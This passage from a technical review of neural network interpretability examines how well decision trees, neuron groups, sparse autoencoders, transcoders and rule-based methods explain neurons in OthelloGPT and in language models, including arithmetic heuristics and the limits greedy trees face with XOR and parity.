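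The selected neurons did no better than this baseline, except in the later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that the ablation left much of the layer intact. Maar also tried fixing each selected neuron at its average activation for positions where its rule holds.

Maar had expected the experiment to succeed and takes its failure as only mild evidence against the bag of heuristics. The experiment covered one specific family of rules, and the criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter. Maar thoroughly checked the code only on the L1N1411 example, where it worked, and warns that it may contain a bug. Maar advises testing a few randomly chosen rules by hand before building a large experiment on them.

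Singh and colleagues got a much better result with a different intervention. They replaced the activations of neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7 with the trees' predictions, over several layers at once. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their average activations made its accuracy drop sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

The two results are compatible. Singh and colleagues left the poorly fitted neurons running, so their test shows that the rule-following neurons matter and that trees can replace them. Maar switched off everything else to test whether the rule-following neurons were enough on their own. The tests also concern different computations. Singh and colleagues found most of their well-fitted neurons in layers 5 and 6, which compute legal moves from the board, whereas flips are tracked mainly in the earlier layers. They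 think these earlier layers build the board in a more distributed way. A real failure in Maar's test would support this, but it would not show whether the missing part is a mixture, many weak rules or a rule outside the chosen family.

### Partial rules in language-model arithmetic

The clearest case of partial rules that add up comes from models of natural language. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four such models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different prompt and measured how the probabilities of the answers to the two prompts changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last time step. From about layer 16 on, the MLPs at that time step write the answer.

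Roughly 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for this. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as being even, and often write information for later layers instead of directly raising an answer's logit.

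A made-up example shows how such neurons can single out 158. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to the logits of numbers that end in 8, and a third adds 1 to the logits of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Together they add 3 to the logit of 158 and at most 2 to the logit of any other number. Given predicates for ranges, last digits and remainders, a decision tree could describe each neuron perfectly, but none of the trees would single out 158.

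To test how much of the arithmetic works like this, Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of heuristic and matched neurons to them. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation on a prompt by the logit its output vector gives to the correct answer, and selected the prompts with the highest values. If the overlap between these prompts and those a heuristic should cover met a threshold of 0.6, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. This procedure classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator. The threshold is lenient, and a neuron can belong to more than one type, so the figure does not mean that 91% of the neurons follow exact rules.

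Removing all neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. The model still solved most of the problems because several unrelated heuristics support each answer. Nikankin and colleagues then chose neurons separately for each prompt, from all the heuristics that should apply to its numbers. Removing these neurons hurt accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

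The model's mistakes are further evidence that the total matters. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect completions, the incorrect ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly smaller. Even an accurate list of rules would therefore not have predicted which prompts fail.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, so their method can find only patterns that people recognise. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, and models that read it digit by digit may compute differently. Still, the study shows that a computation can be spread over neurons that are individually readable.

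### Groups that share neurons

Neurons can also combine in a hierarchy, with some shared across a broad concept and others added for more specific ones. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) looked for groups of MLP neurons that are regularly active together in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It used a factorisation that rebuilds each activation pattern as a sum of sparse groups. The groups for the seven days of the week all shared a core of neurons, those for Saturday and Sunday had further neurons in common, and each day had some of its own.

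Shafran and colleagues then gave GPT-2 Large the neutral prompt "I think that" and amplified either the core or the neurons exclusive to one day. These are some of the resulting changes in the logits:

| Amplified neurons | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Only Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only Thursday | −0.9 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
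| Only Saturday | −0.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |

The core promotes every day, and the exclusive neurons mostly promote their own day and suppress the others, though the neurons for Saturday, for example, also raise Sunday a little. This suggests that the model forms "Saturday" by adding a general part and a specific part. The experiment amplified the parts separately, so tests of both together are needed to establish whether their effects add. A tree for a core neuron could correctly show that the neuron responds to text about a day of the week and still miss its role in picking out Saturday.

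The groups also consistently outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering, which means amplifying a feature to make the model write about a concept. SAEs are trained networks that rewrite activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. The groups often matched or beat a method that had labelled examples of the concept. A language model scored the results, and its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 50 (a rank correlation of 0.8). Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer, so it is unknown whether the groups would be equally clean with thousands per layer.

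### How widely language models spread their computations

How many neurons a computation is spread over seems to depend on the task. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained linear probes on older models such as BERT and looked for the smallest set of neurons that kept almost all of a probe's accuracy. The probes needed 4% of BERT's neurons to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and 15% to label each word's syntactic role in its sentence. In some other models, labelling syntactic roles took a third of the neurons.

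The information for the syntactic task was also redundant. The probe was right 75% of the time with only the most useful fifth of BERT's neurons, and 71% of the time with a random fifth. On the simpler labels, the figures were 90% and 28%. These results show what information a probe can extract, but not whether the model uses it. Durrani and colleagues count any coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron.

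The size of a circuit, meaning the set of components needed for a task, depends heavily on the coordinates used to measure it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers turned away from neurons partly because earlier comparisons with SAEs measured the wrong thing, the MLP's output after its neurons have written to the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function favours alignment with the neurons but not with the output's coordinates.

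Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. With a better estimate of the effects, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. This circuit was as sparse as those made from SAE units. Using neurons also avoids the error that an SAE leaves because it reproduces the activations only approximately, an error that nobody can interpret.

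In a second study, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a cluster changed the model's top prediction in line with the cluster's supposed role, except for the "state" cluster. In most of the 50 questions of this type, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

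This is strong evidence against the view that language models spread every computation over whole layers. It is weaker evidence that single neurons have readable rules, because a circuit can be sparse and still mix its features. In the Hadamard example, 16 neurons form a complete circuit for any one of the features. That circuit would be very sparse in a layer of thousands of neurons, yet a depth-4 tree explains only a quarter of each neuron's variance. The neuron that switches between capital and state seems to have a clear role of its own. The 23 neurons in the clusters are less representative, since Arora and colleagues chose them from the 257 for their meaningful descriptions.

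The results may also transfer poorly to OthelloGPT, which uses an older MLP design without gates. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs, in which one set of values gates another, have made neurons sparser. Even in Llama, they think a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret one by one, and they call for principled ways to cluster the neurons and describe each cluster as a whole.

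## Fitting trees to neuron groups and learned directions

Even when a researcher knows which neurons belong together, it is unclear what a tree should predict about them. One could fit a single tree to the whole group, or replace the neurons with combinations that are easier to describe. Neurons can also serve as the conditions of a rule instead of its target, and the tree's questions can themselves become weighted sums. These four extensions have different costs:

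| Extension | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree for a group | Board predicates and the activations of all neurons in the group | One tree with a vector of average activations at each leaf | Someone has to choose the group, and the overall fit can be poor even if one direction fits perfectly |
| Directions first, then trees | Board predicates and the values of a learned combination of neurons | One ordinary tree per direction | Finding the directions takes training or labels, and the model may not use them |
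| Neurons as conditions | On-or-off values of several neurons | A rule for an outcome, such as a legal move | The neurons themselves still need an explanation |
| Oblique splits | Weighted sums of board predicates | A tree with fewer but longer questions | The search is enormous and the questions are harder to read |

Singh and colleagues proposed trees for subspaces but did not test them. There seem to be no published results on OthelloGPT for trees that predict several neurons at once or split on weighted sums. In the closest experiment, Zhang fitted trees to the units of a learned dictionary.

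### One tree for a group of neurons

A multi-output tree predicts a vector *a* of *k* activations instead of a single number. If Σ(*S*) is the covariance matrix of the activations in a group of positions *S*, the algorithm picks the predicate that minimises

$$\frac{|S_1|}{|S|}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(S_1) + \frac{|S_0|}{|S|}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(S_0)$$

The trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, which here are the variances of the *k* neurons. As with a single neuron, there is a simpler equivalent, which is to maximise

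$$q(1-q)\,\lVert \bar a_1 - \bar a_0 \rVert^2$$

where *ā*₁ and *ā*₀ are now vectors of averages. Scoring a split takes about *k* times as much arithmetic as before, so the computation costs roughly the same as fitting *k* separate trees. The saving is that a person has only one tree to read.

This works well for redundant neurons. If ten neurons follow the same rule with independent noise, their evidence for the right split adds up while the noise partly cancels. It works less well if one neuron varies far more than the rest, because that neuron determines most of the splits.

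The choice of splits does not depend on the axes used to describe the group. Suppose we rotate the activations, replacing *a* with *Qa*, where *QᵀQ* is the identity matrix. The covariance becomes *QΣQᵀ*, and

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma Q^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Q^\top Q) = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

Every candidate split keeps its score, so the algorithm grows the same tree, and only the vectors at the leaves rotate. (Rescaling each neuron to the same variance would stop one neuron from dominating, but the result would then depend on the axes again.)

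This does not solve the Hadamard example, in which 16 neurons mix 16 independent features. The total variance of the 16 neurons is 16, and undoing the rotation shows that each feature contributes exactly 1. The four questions in a tree of depth 4 remove 4 of that variance, so the R² is still 4/16. The tree has to predict all 16 features at once because no single direction has been chosen as the target.

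The leaves do contain a clue to the directions, though. For any weighted combination *w·a* of the neurons, one split on a predicate gives an R² of

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\bigl(w\cdot(\bar a_1-\bar a_0)\bigr)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

This is largest when *w* is proportional to Σ⁻¹(*ā*₁ − *ā*₀). In the Hadamard example, splitting on *s*₅ gives the combination that recovers *s*₅, with an R² of 1, although the same split explains only 1/16 of the total variance. A split can therefore have a low total R² and still fully explain one direction.

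Learning a direction for a predicate is close to training a linear probe for it, and both can overfit. With 2,048 neurons to combine, a direction can fit the training positions by chance, so one has to test it on other games. The method also finds directions only for facts already on the list of predicates.

### Directions from factorisation and probes

Every direction in the Hadamard example has the same variance, so principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, cannot distinguish a feature from a mixture of features. Finding the feature directions requires either labels or a further assumption, such as that features are sparse.

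The neuron groups that Shafran and colleagues found in language models come from a factorisation based on sparsity. They collected the activations in a matrix *A*, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of *Z* represents a group, with a positive or negative weight for each neuron, and the matching row of *Y* contains that group's strength at every token. In the earlier example, where feature P produced the activations (3, 1) in two neurons and feature Q produced (1, 3), the columns of *Z* would be (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the rows of *Y* would contain the strengths of P and Q. The algorithm starts from random matrices and updates *Z* and *Y* in turn. It keeps only the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of *Z* to keep each group small.

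A tree could take one row of *Y* as its target, but Shafran and colleagues fitted no trees. Instead, they asked a language model to describe each group from the text that activated it most, and then to write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups matched the fitting sentences better on average than the neutral ones, a result comparable to or better than that of SAEs. This test is less strict than a tree's score, which counts every false alarm and every miss. A tree would also need a complete list of predicates, which ordinary text lacks.

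OthelloGPT has such a list, so linear probes can supply directions for it. Using a probe's reading directly as the target would be circular, since a tree fitted to the reading of "D3 is *mine*" would ask whether D3 is *mine* and stop. A more useful target is the amount that a layer's neurons together write along the probe's direction. If *aᵢ* is neuron *i*'s activation and *vᵢ* its output vector, the layer's total push along a probe direction *w* is

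$$\sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

This is one number per position, so an ordinary tree can predict it. For the neurons that push C4 towards *yours*, the tree would describe their combined effect, including cases where one neuron corrects another. There seem to be no published results for this target either.

The 192 directions for the board also have structure in common, which could help in choosing groups of them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each of the three states. A linear map turns the residual stream into a matrix *B*, and the score for square *s* being in state *c* is

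$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to the same size by a standard method, accuracy was only 85%, so the saving comes from the division into squares and states and not just from general redundancy. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on layer 5 and got 99.2% for the factored probe and 99.4% for the linear one.

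The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, many more than when Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on random codes for the same positions. A researcher could therefore fit trees to blocks of related directions instead of 192 separate ones. But building such a probe requires knowing about squares and their states beforehand, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores the board in this form.

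A probe's accuracy is also easy to overrate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) fitted a linear decoder to a record of which Othello discs had been placed where, ignoring all flips. The decoder classified 80% of squares correctly as *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, and 76% as black, white or empty. A probe for *mine* and *yours* must therefore exceed 80% accuracy to show that the model tracks flips. The 75% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues found for linear probes on colour can be reached without tracking flips.

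### How well sparse dictionaries recover known features

SAEs look for directions without labels. An SAE approximates an activation vector *x* as

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b$$

where the *dᵢ* are learned directions, *b* is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths *fᵢ* are above zero for any one input. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its units describe what the layer computes. In either case a tree can predict when a unit is active.

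The board gives an unusually strict test of whether the units match known features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and proposed two scores. For coverage, they find the single unit that best detects each fact, such as "D3 is *mine*", and average the F1 scores over all facts. For board reconstruction, they label each unit with the facts that hold at least 95% of the time when it is active, rebuild the board from the labels of all active units, and compute the F1 of the result.

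Cao and colleagues applied these scores to eight types of SAE with 8,192 units each, trained on OthelloGPT's layer 5. Coverage was about 0.5 at best. The highest possible score was 0.667, because the calculation divided by 192 facts but left out the 64 about empty squares. Averaged over the other 128 facts, the best coverage would be about 0.75. A unit that was always active would score about 0.4 on whether a square is *mine*, which is true in roughly a quarter of positions. The best single units are informative but far from exact, although linear probes recover the same facts from the same layer with 99% accuracy.

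Cao and colleagues cite an earlier report by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. That is only 5% of the features, even though the directions exist, so in these cases the dictionaries mostly failed to pick them out as single units.

Board reconstruction was better in some cases. When Cao and colleagues compared the eight types at a similar sparsity, with about 219 units active per position, the F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A dictionary can therefore represent most of the board even if few units match a single square. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to a common configuration of pieces. Such a unit is a reliable sign of each fact in the configuration but misses most positions where only one of those facts holds. A decision tree may still capture this unit, because it can describe the configuration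 as an AND. Low coverage shows that the units are not the board features people had in mind, but they may still follow some other short rule.

A dictionary could also contain readable units that the network does not use. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which one can check for this. They trained it on children's stories and gave each MLP 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active pass on their values, so the true sparse units are known. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the correct number of units and the correct number active at once.

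For each true neuron, Korznikov and colleagues found the SAE unit and the transcoder unit with the most similar output vectors. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.465 for the SAE (an angle of about 62°) and 0.709 for the transcoder (about 45°). Even the transcoder did not fully recover the neurons under these favourable conditions, so a tree could fit one of its units perfectly and still describe something a little different from what the layer computes.

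### Zhang's trees for dictionary units

Zhang tested how readable such units are in a transformer trained on random games of Othello on a 6×6 board. The model has six layers, a residual stream 128 numbers wide and 512 neurons per MLP. In a position with N legal moves, the model's top N predictions were counted, and 99.62% of these were legal overall. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder to replace the MLP and an SAE to reconstruct the residual stream, both with 8,192 units. Accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% when any one of them was swapped in. Many units never fired, and the number in use ranged from about 530 to more than 5,000.

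Zhang then fitted trees to each unit that fired often enough, to predict whether it was on or off. The trees could choose from about 700 predicates, more than twice as many as Singh and colleagues used for a larger board. The predicates covered the colours and relative labels of the discs, recent moves, the directions of flips, and the numbers of discs and legal moves. For each unit, Zhang tried trees up to ten questions deep and kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, if there was one. Most of these trees needed at most four questions.

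| Layer | Transcoder units | F1 > 0.99 | F1 > 0.90 | SAE units | F1 > 0.99 | F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

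Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later ones complex, distributed representations. Some of the early rules are very simple. One SAE unit in layer 0 is active until someone plays square 8. Zhang calls this a sequence tracker, but for any square outside the centre four, "not yet played" means the same as "empty", which is one of the basic board facts. A transcoder unit in layer 1 responds when the board has at least 28 discs and there are fewer than three legal moves. Another transcoder unit, in layer 4, responds when square 8 holds an opponent's disc.

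The downward trend depends on the cut-off and on whether one counts units or percentages. With a cut-off of 0.90, the transcoders do better at layer 5 than at layers 2, 3 and 4. Zhang notes that most of these fits come from deep trees that people cannot really follow, which is a fair reason to prefer the stricter cut-off. But even at 0.99, the SAE for layer 5 has 280 well-described units, more than in any earlier layer. Its percentage is low because it also has so many units that are not well described.

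The decline is more convincing for the units that matter most to the model's predictions. Zhang removed as many of the least active transcoder units in each layer as possible while keeping accuracy above roughly 99.5%. In layer 0, 150 of the 291 remaining units had trees with an F1 above 0.99, compared with only two of 800 in layer 5.

### Whether superposition caused the earlier ceiling

Zhang attributes the lower ceiling on how well trees fit single neurons to superposition. The Hadamard example shows that superposition can have this effect. Korznikov and colleagues also produced the effect in a language model. When they trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. But Zhang's results don't establish that this happened in OthelloGPT.

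Zhang fitted no trees to the raw neurons of the 6×6 model, so the comparison has to use the neuron trees of Singh and colleagues, which differ in model, board, predicates and depth limits. The depth limit probably matters little for the best units, since most of their trees were shallow, but the extra predicates could matter more.

The sampling also makes Zhang's F1 scores hard to compare with R². Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where a unit was on and off, although most units are off most of the time. If a tree detects a share *r* of the positions where the unit fires and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of the others, and the unit fires in a share *π* of positions, then

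$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f + \pi}$$

The same tree could count as nearly perfect in one study and as a failure in the other. With *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, its F1 is 0.99 on balanced data. If the unit fires in 1% of positions, the tree's F1 on ordinary games is only about 0.66, because half of the positions it flags are false positives. If the unit's activation is also always 0 or 1, the tree's R² is about 0.49, below the cut-off of 0.7 that Singh and colleagues used.

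This case is realistic, since an average of 13.6 of the 543 transcoder units in use in layer 0 were active at a time, which means the average unit fired in 2.5% of positions. At that rate the F1 would be 0.83. The thesis describes no separate test on ordinary games, so the published scores are probably too high for many rare units. The simplest rules are safer, because a tree with no errors on the sample has no false alarms for the correction to multiply. Even then, Zhang's minimum of three active examples is very little evidence for a unit that rarely fires.

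Preserving the model's accuracy also does not prove that the dictionaries' unreadable units reflect the model itself. Zhang trained the dictionaries only to keep the model's final predictions correct and to use few units. The training did not penalise a transcoder whose output differed from the original MLP's, as long as the later layers still predicted the right moves. Some units, readable or not, may therefore belong to a new solution that the dictionary learned.

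The pattern across layers is another reason for caution. Singh and colleagues found most of their well-fitted neurons in layers 5 and 6 of eight, whereas Zhang's best fits are in the first layer. If sparse dictionaries mainly produced cleaner versions of the neurons, we might expect the same layers to do well in both studies. Settling this would require fitting trees to the neurons and dictionary units of the same layer, with the same predicates and depth, and scoring both on the same unbalanced games.

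### Neurons as conditions in a rule

All the methods so far use trees to explain neurons or combinations of them. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead uses neurons as conditions in rules that explain a classifier's answer. A rule such as "neuron A is active AND neuron B is active" can describe a group of neurons even if nobody knows what each one responds to.

For each neuron and each class, the method looks for the activation threshold *t* with the highest purity. Purity is the share of the class's inputs for which the neuron's activation is at least *t*, plus the share of all other inputs for which it is below *t*. A perfect detector has a purity of 2, and a neuron unrelated to the class has about 1. The best neurons become predicates that are true when the activation reaches the threshold. The method turns each combination of true and false values that occurs in the class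 into an AND clause, and joins these clauses with OR to form a DNF rule. A decision tree then shortens the rule by dropping conditions that do not help separate the classes.

Geng and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a six-layer language model that another developer had trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. They started with 15 neurons per class. The shortened rules for the last layer had between 20 and 38 clauses per class, averaging four to six conditions each. These rules classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model. Rules from the first layer classified 38.92% correctly.

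The rules and the model can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Each is wrong on about 19% of the tweets, and if they were never wrong on the same tweets, they would disagree on almost 39%. The last layer is also the easiest place to succeed, because the network has nearly finished separating the classes there.

Explaining the neurons in terms of the input is harder. Geng and colleagues masked words to see whether a rule stopped applying. For sadness, the last layer's main rule depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". A classifier based on the words found this way had an F1 of 0.499 for sadness, better than the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary but still poor. So the rules lose much of their accuracy when their conditions are words instead of neurons.

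In their test on an artificial problem, each input consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is positive if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. A standard tree algorithm working directly from the inputs was right 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, because neither number alone helps predict the label. Rules built from the network's neurons reached 89.6%, since the neurons had already combined the two numbers. A rival method, CGXplain, reached 96.7%.

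In OthelloGPT, one could apply the method to whether D1 is a legal move. If one neuron detects a diagonal that makes D1 legal and another detects a row that does, the rule would be "the first is active OR the second is active". This rule would connect neurons that are copies of, or alternatives to, each other, which separate trees don't do. One could then use the board predicates to explain each neuron.

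A DNF rule would poorly describe a group of neurons whose many weak contributions add up. Suppose a move becomes likely when any 8 of 15 neurons are active. The rule would need 6,435 AND clauses, one for each possible set of eight. The thresholds also discard the strength of each activation, which matters when one strong neuron can outweigh several weak ones.

### Splits on weighted sums

An oblique tree can express the condition "at least 8 of 15" as a single question. Instead of testing one predicate, each split compares a weighted sum of predicates with a threshold:

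$$w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_m p_m > \theta$$

An ordinary split is an oblique split with only one nonzero weight. For a single linear neuron in the Hadamard example, an ordinary split explains 1/16 of the variance (about 6%), while an oblique split on the signed sum that the neuron computes explains 64%. Four levels of oblique splits explain almost all of the variance, because the tree has 16 leaves and the sum has only 17 possible values.

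But each oblique split then tests a weighted sum with 16 weights, which is no easier to read than a linear regression. Oblique splits are more useful when a neuron combines a sum with a logical condition, for example if it fires when a square is empty and most of the squares around it are occupied. A linear regression fits such a neuron badly because of the AND, and an ordinary tree does because of the count.

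Some of Zhang's predicates are oblique splits that a person chose in advance. For example, "at least 28 discs on the board" adds up the occupied squares and applies a threshold. A tree whose only predicates were single squares would need a very deep path to count to 28. OthelloGPT's clock neurons, which respond to how far the game has gone, pose the same problem for Singh and colleagues' 320 predicates. Zhang lists splitting on one predicate at a time as a limitation of the trees.

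Finding the sums automatically takes a lot of computation. Even if every weight must be −1, 0 or 1, 320 predicates allow more than 10¹⁵² combinations at each split, so an algorithm can't try them all and can only search for a good one. Limiting each sum to three predicates leaves about 22 million combinations, not counting the thresholds, while an ordinary tree has only 320 predicates to try. With so many candidates, some will fit the training games by accident, and this is more likely in the small groups near the bottom of the tree.

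Geng and colleagues define a rule language that allows thresholds on linear and even nonlinear combinations of inputs, with a penalty for complicated expressions. But in their experiments they used ordinary trees for the numerical data and masked words for the tweets, so they did not test whether such thresholds would describe neurons better, or whether people could still read the resulting rules.

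## Long conditions, parity and missing inputs

A tree can also fail on a neuron that works alone and follows an exact rule. The rule may have more conditions than the tree has levels. The conditions may each be uninformative on their own, so the algorithm never finds them. Or the rule may depend on a fact that is not in the list of predicates. A low R² does not distinguish these three cases, but raising the depth limit mainly helps when the rule is too long.

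### Rules with more conditions than levels

A move flips *n* discs along a line if its square is empty, the next *n* squares are *yours* and the square after them is *mine*. That makes *n* + 2 conditions, so a path of four questions can check them all only when *n* is 1 or 2. The longest lines on an 8×8 board have eight squares, so *n* can be as high as 6.

This table shows the effect of the limit on hypothetical neurons that each detect a single line, with activation 1 when all the line's conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The last two columns assume that each condition holds in a third of positions, independently of the others. Real squares are not independent, so these columns are only illustrative. The 6,000 games give about 354,000 positions, 59 per game.

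| Discs flipped | Conditions | Lines on the board | Positions where all conditions hold | Best R² at depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 336 | 13,111 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 260 | 4,370 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 192 | 1,457 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 132 | 486 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 7 | 80 | 162 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 8 | 36 | 54 | 0.01 |

The lines add up to 1,036, the number of board patterns that Lin and colleagues counted. This total includes 76 lines that start on the four centre squares, which are never empty. About 42% of the 1,036 lines have more than four conditions.

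The R² values come from a short formula. The best tree of depth 4 tests four of the conditions and puts all positions where those four hold into one leaf. If the neuron is active in a share *s* of that leaf and a share *p* of all positions, then

$$R^2 = \frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

For a neuron that rarely fires, this is close to *s*. With five conditions, *s* is 1/3. On a real board it may be much higher, because the tested squares give some information about the untested one. In the earlier example with C0, the leaf with a missing condition was still right 80% of the time.

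Raising the depth limit would not be enough for the longest lines. In the table, all eight conditions hold in 54 positions, barely above the minimum of 50 that Singh and colleagues required for a leaf. A set of games that happened to contain five fewer such positions would rule out the last split.

The depth limit lowers the score much less for a neuron that responds to captures of any length in one direction. Under the same assumptions, captures of one or two discs make up 89% of the positions where it fires, and a tree of depth 4 reaches an R² of about 0.91. The neuron would count as well explained, although its rule leaves out every capture of three or more discs.

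Several short patterns can also use up a tree's levels. Suppose a neuron fires when a move at C0 flips one disc along either a diagonal or a row. The tree tests whether C0 is empty, then tests two squares on the diagonal. If the second square doesn't match, the tree must still test two squares on the row, for a total of five tests. With three directions, the total can reach seven. This matters because the 610 pattern neurons that Lin and colleagues found each detected a set of patterns for one move.

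A square also has three states, but each question has only two answers, so a path may use two levels to establish that E2 is *mine*, first ruling out *yours* and then *empty*. Singh and colleagues merge such pairs when they write out a rule, which shortens the rule but leaves both levels in the tree.

The trees used to choose the number of games had eight levels and predicted whether a neuron was on or off. The main trees predicted the activation itself, so comparing the two sets of scores would not isolate the effect of depth.

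### Facts that matter only together

The exclusive or (XOR) of two facts is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose a neuron computes the XOR of two independent predicates, each true half of the time. If a tree splits on one predicate, the neuron is active in half of the positions on each side. The two averages are equal, so by the formula given earlier the split reduces the variance by ½ × ½ × 0² = 0. Splitting each side on the other predicate then reduces the variance by ½ × ½ × 1² = ¼, which is all of it. The two levels of splits together give an R² of 1, but the algorithm chooses each split by how much that split alone reduces the variance, which is 0 for the first one.

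The label *mine* combines a disc's colour with whose turn it is. If the predicates covered only those two kinds of fact, a neuron for "D5 is *mine*" would look like the negation of an XOR, and a greedy tree might never find the two facts. Singh and colleagues' list of predicates includes *mine* and *yours*, so the tree needs only one split. Linear probes have the same difficulty with colours. Zhang confirmed this on the 6×6 board, where the probes at their best layers reached 98.0% for relative labels and 75.5% for colours.

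Leaving out the turn as well would make the task nearly impossible. The board starts with four discs and each move adds one, so it is Black's turn when the number of discs is even, unless someone has passed. Parity is whether a count is even or odd, and it extends XOR to any number of facts. Here it depends on all 60 squares outside the centre, and skipping even one can leave the turn undecided, so a tree would need paths of up to 60 questions to work out whose turn it is.

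Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved that greedy trees have a general problem with such functions. They assume *d* independent predicates, each true half of the time, and *n* training examples. If the target is the XOR of two predicates, the probability that the path for a given input ever tests either of them is at most

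$$\frac{2(\log_2 n + 2)}{d-1}$$

For 354,000 positions and 320 predicates, this chance is about 13% even with no limit on the tree's depth, and smaller with only four levels. If the algorithm in effect picks predicates at random until it hits one of the two, only about 2% of paths reach one early enough to use the other. Othello positions do not meet the assumptions, so these figures show only how severe the problem can be.

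Tan and colleagues also give a test for which functions greedy trees struggle to learn. They code each predicate as a feature *x* that is +1 or −1, and write the target as a sum of products of these features. Greedy trees can generally learn the function if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ passes, but *x*₁*x*₂ alone fails because it adds two at once. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with *d* for functions that fail the test, but only logarithmically for functions that pass.

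An AND of any length passes, because multiplying out (1 + *x*₁)(1 + *x*₂)… gives products of every size. Each condition of a long AND is therefore slightly informative by itself. In the table's example with eight conditions, the best first split explains 0.03% of the variance. That is a small share, but every position where the neuron fires meets the split's condition, which would rarely happen by chance.

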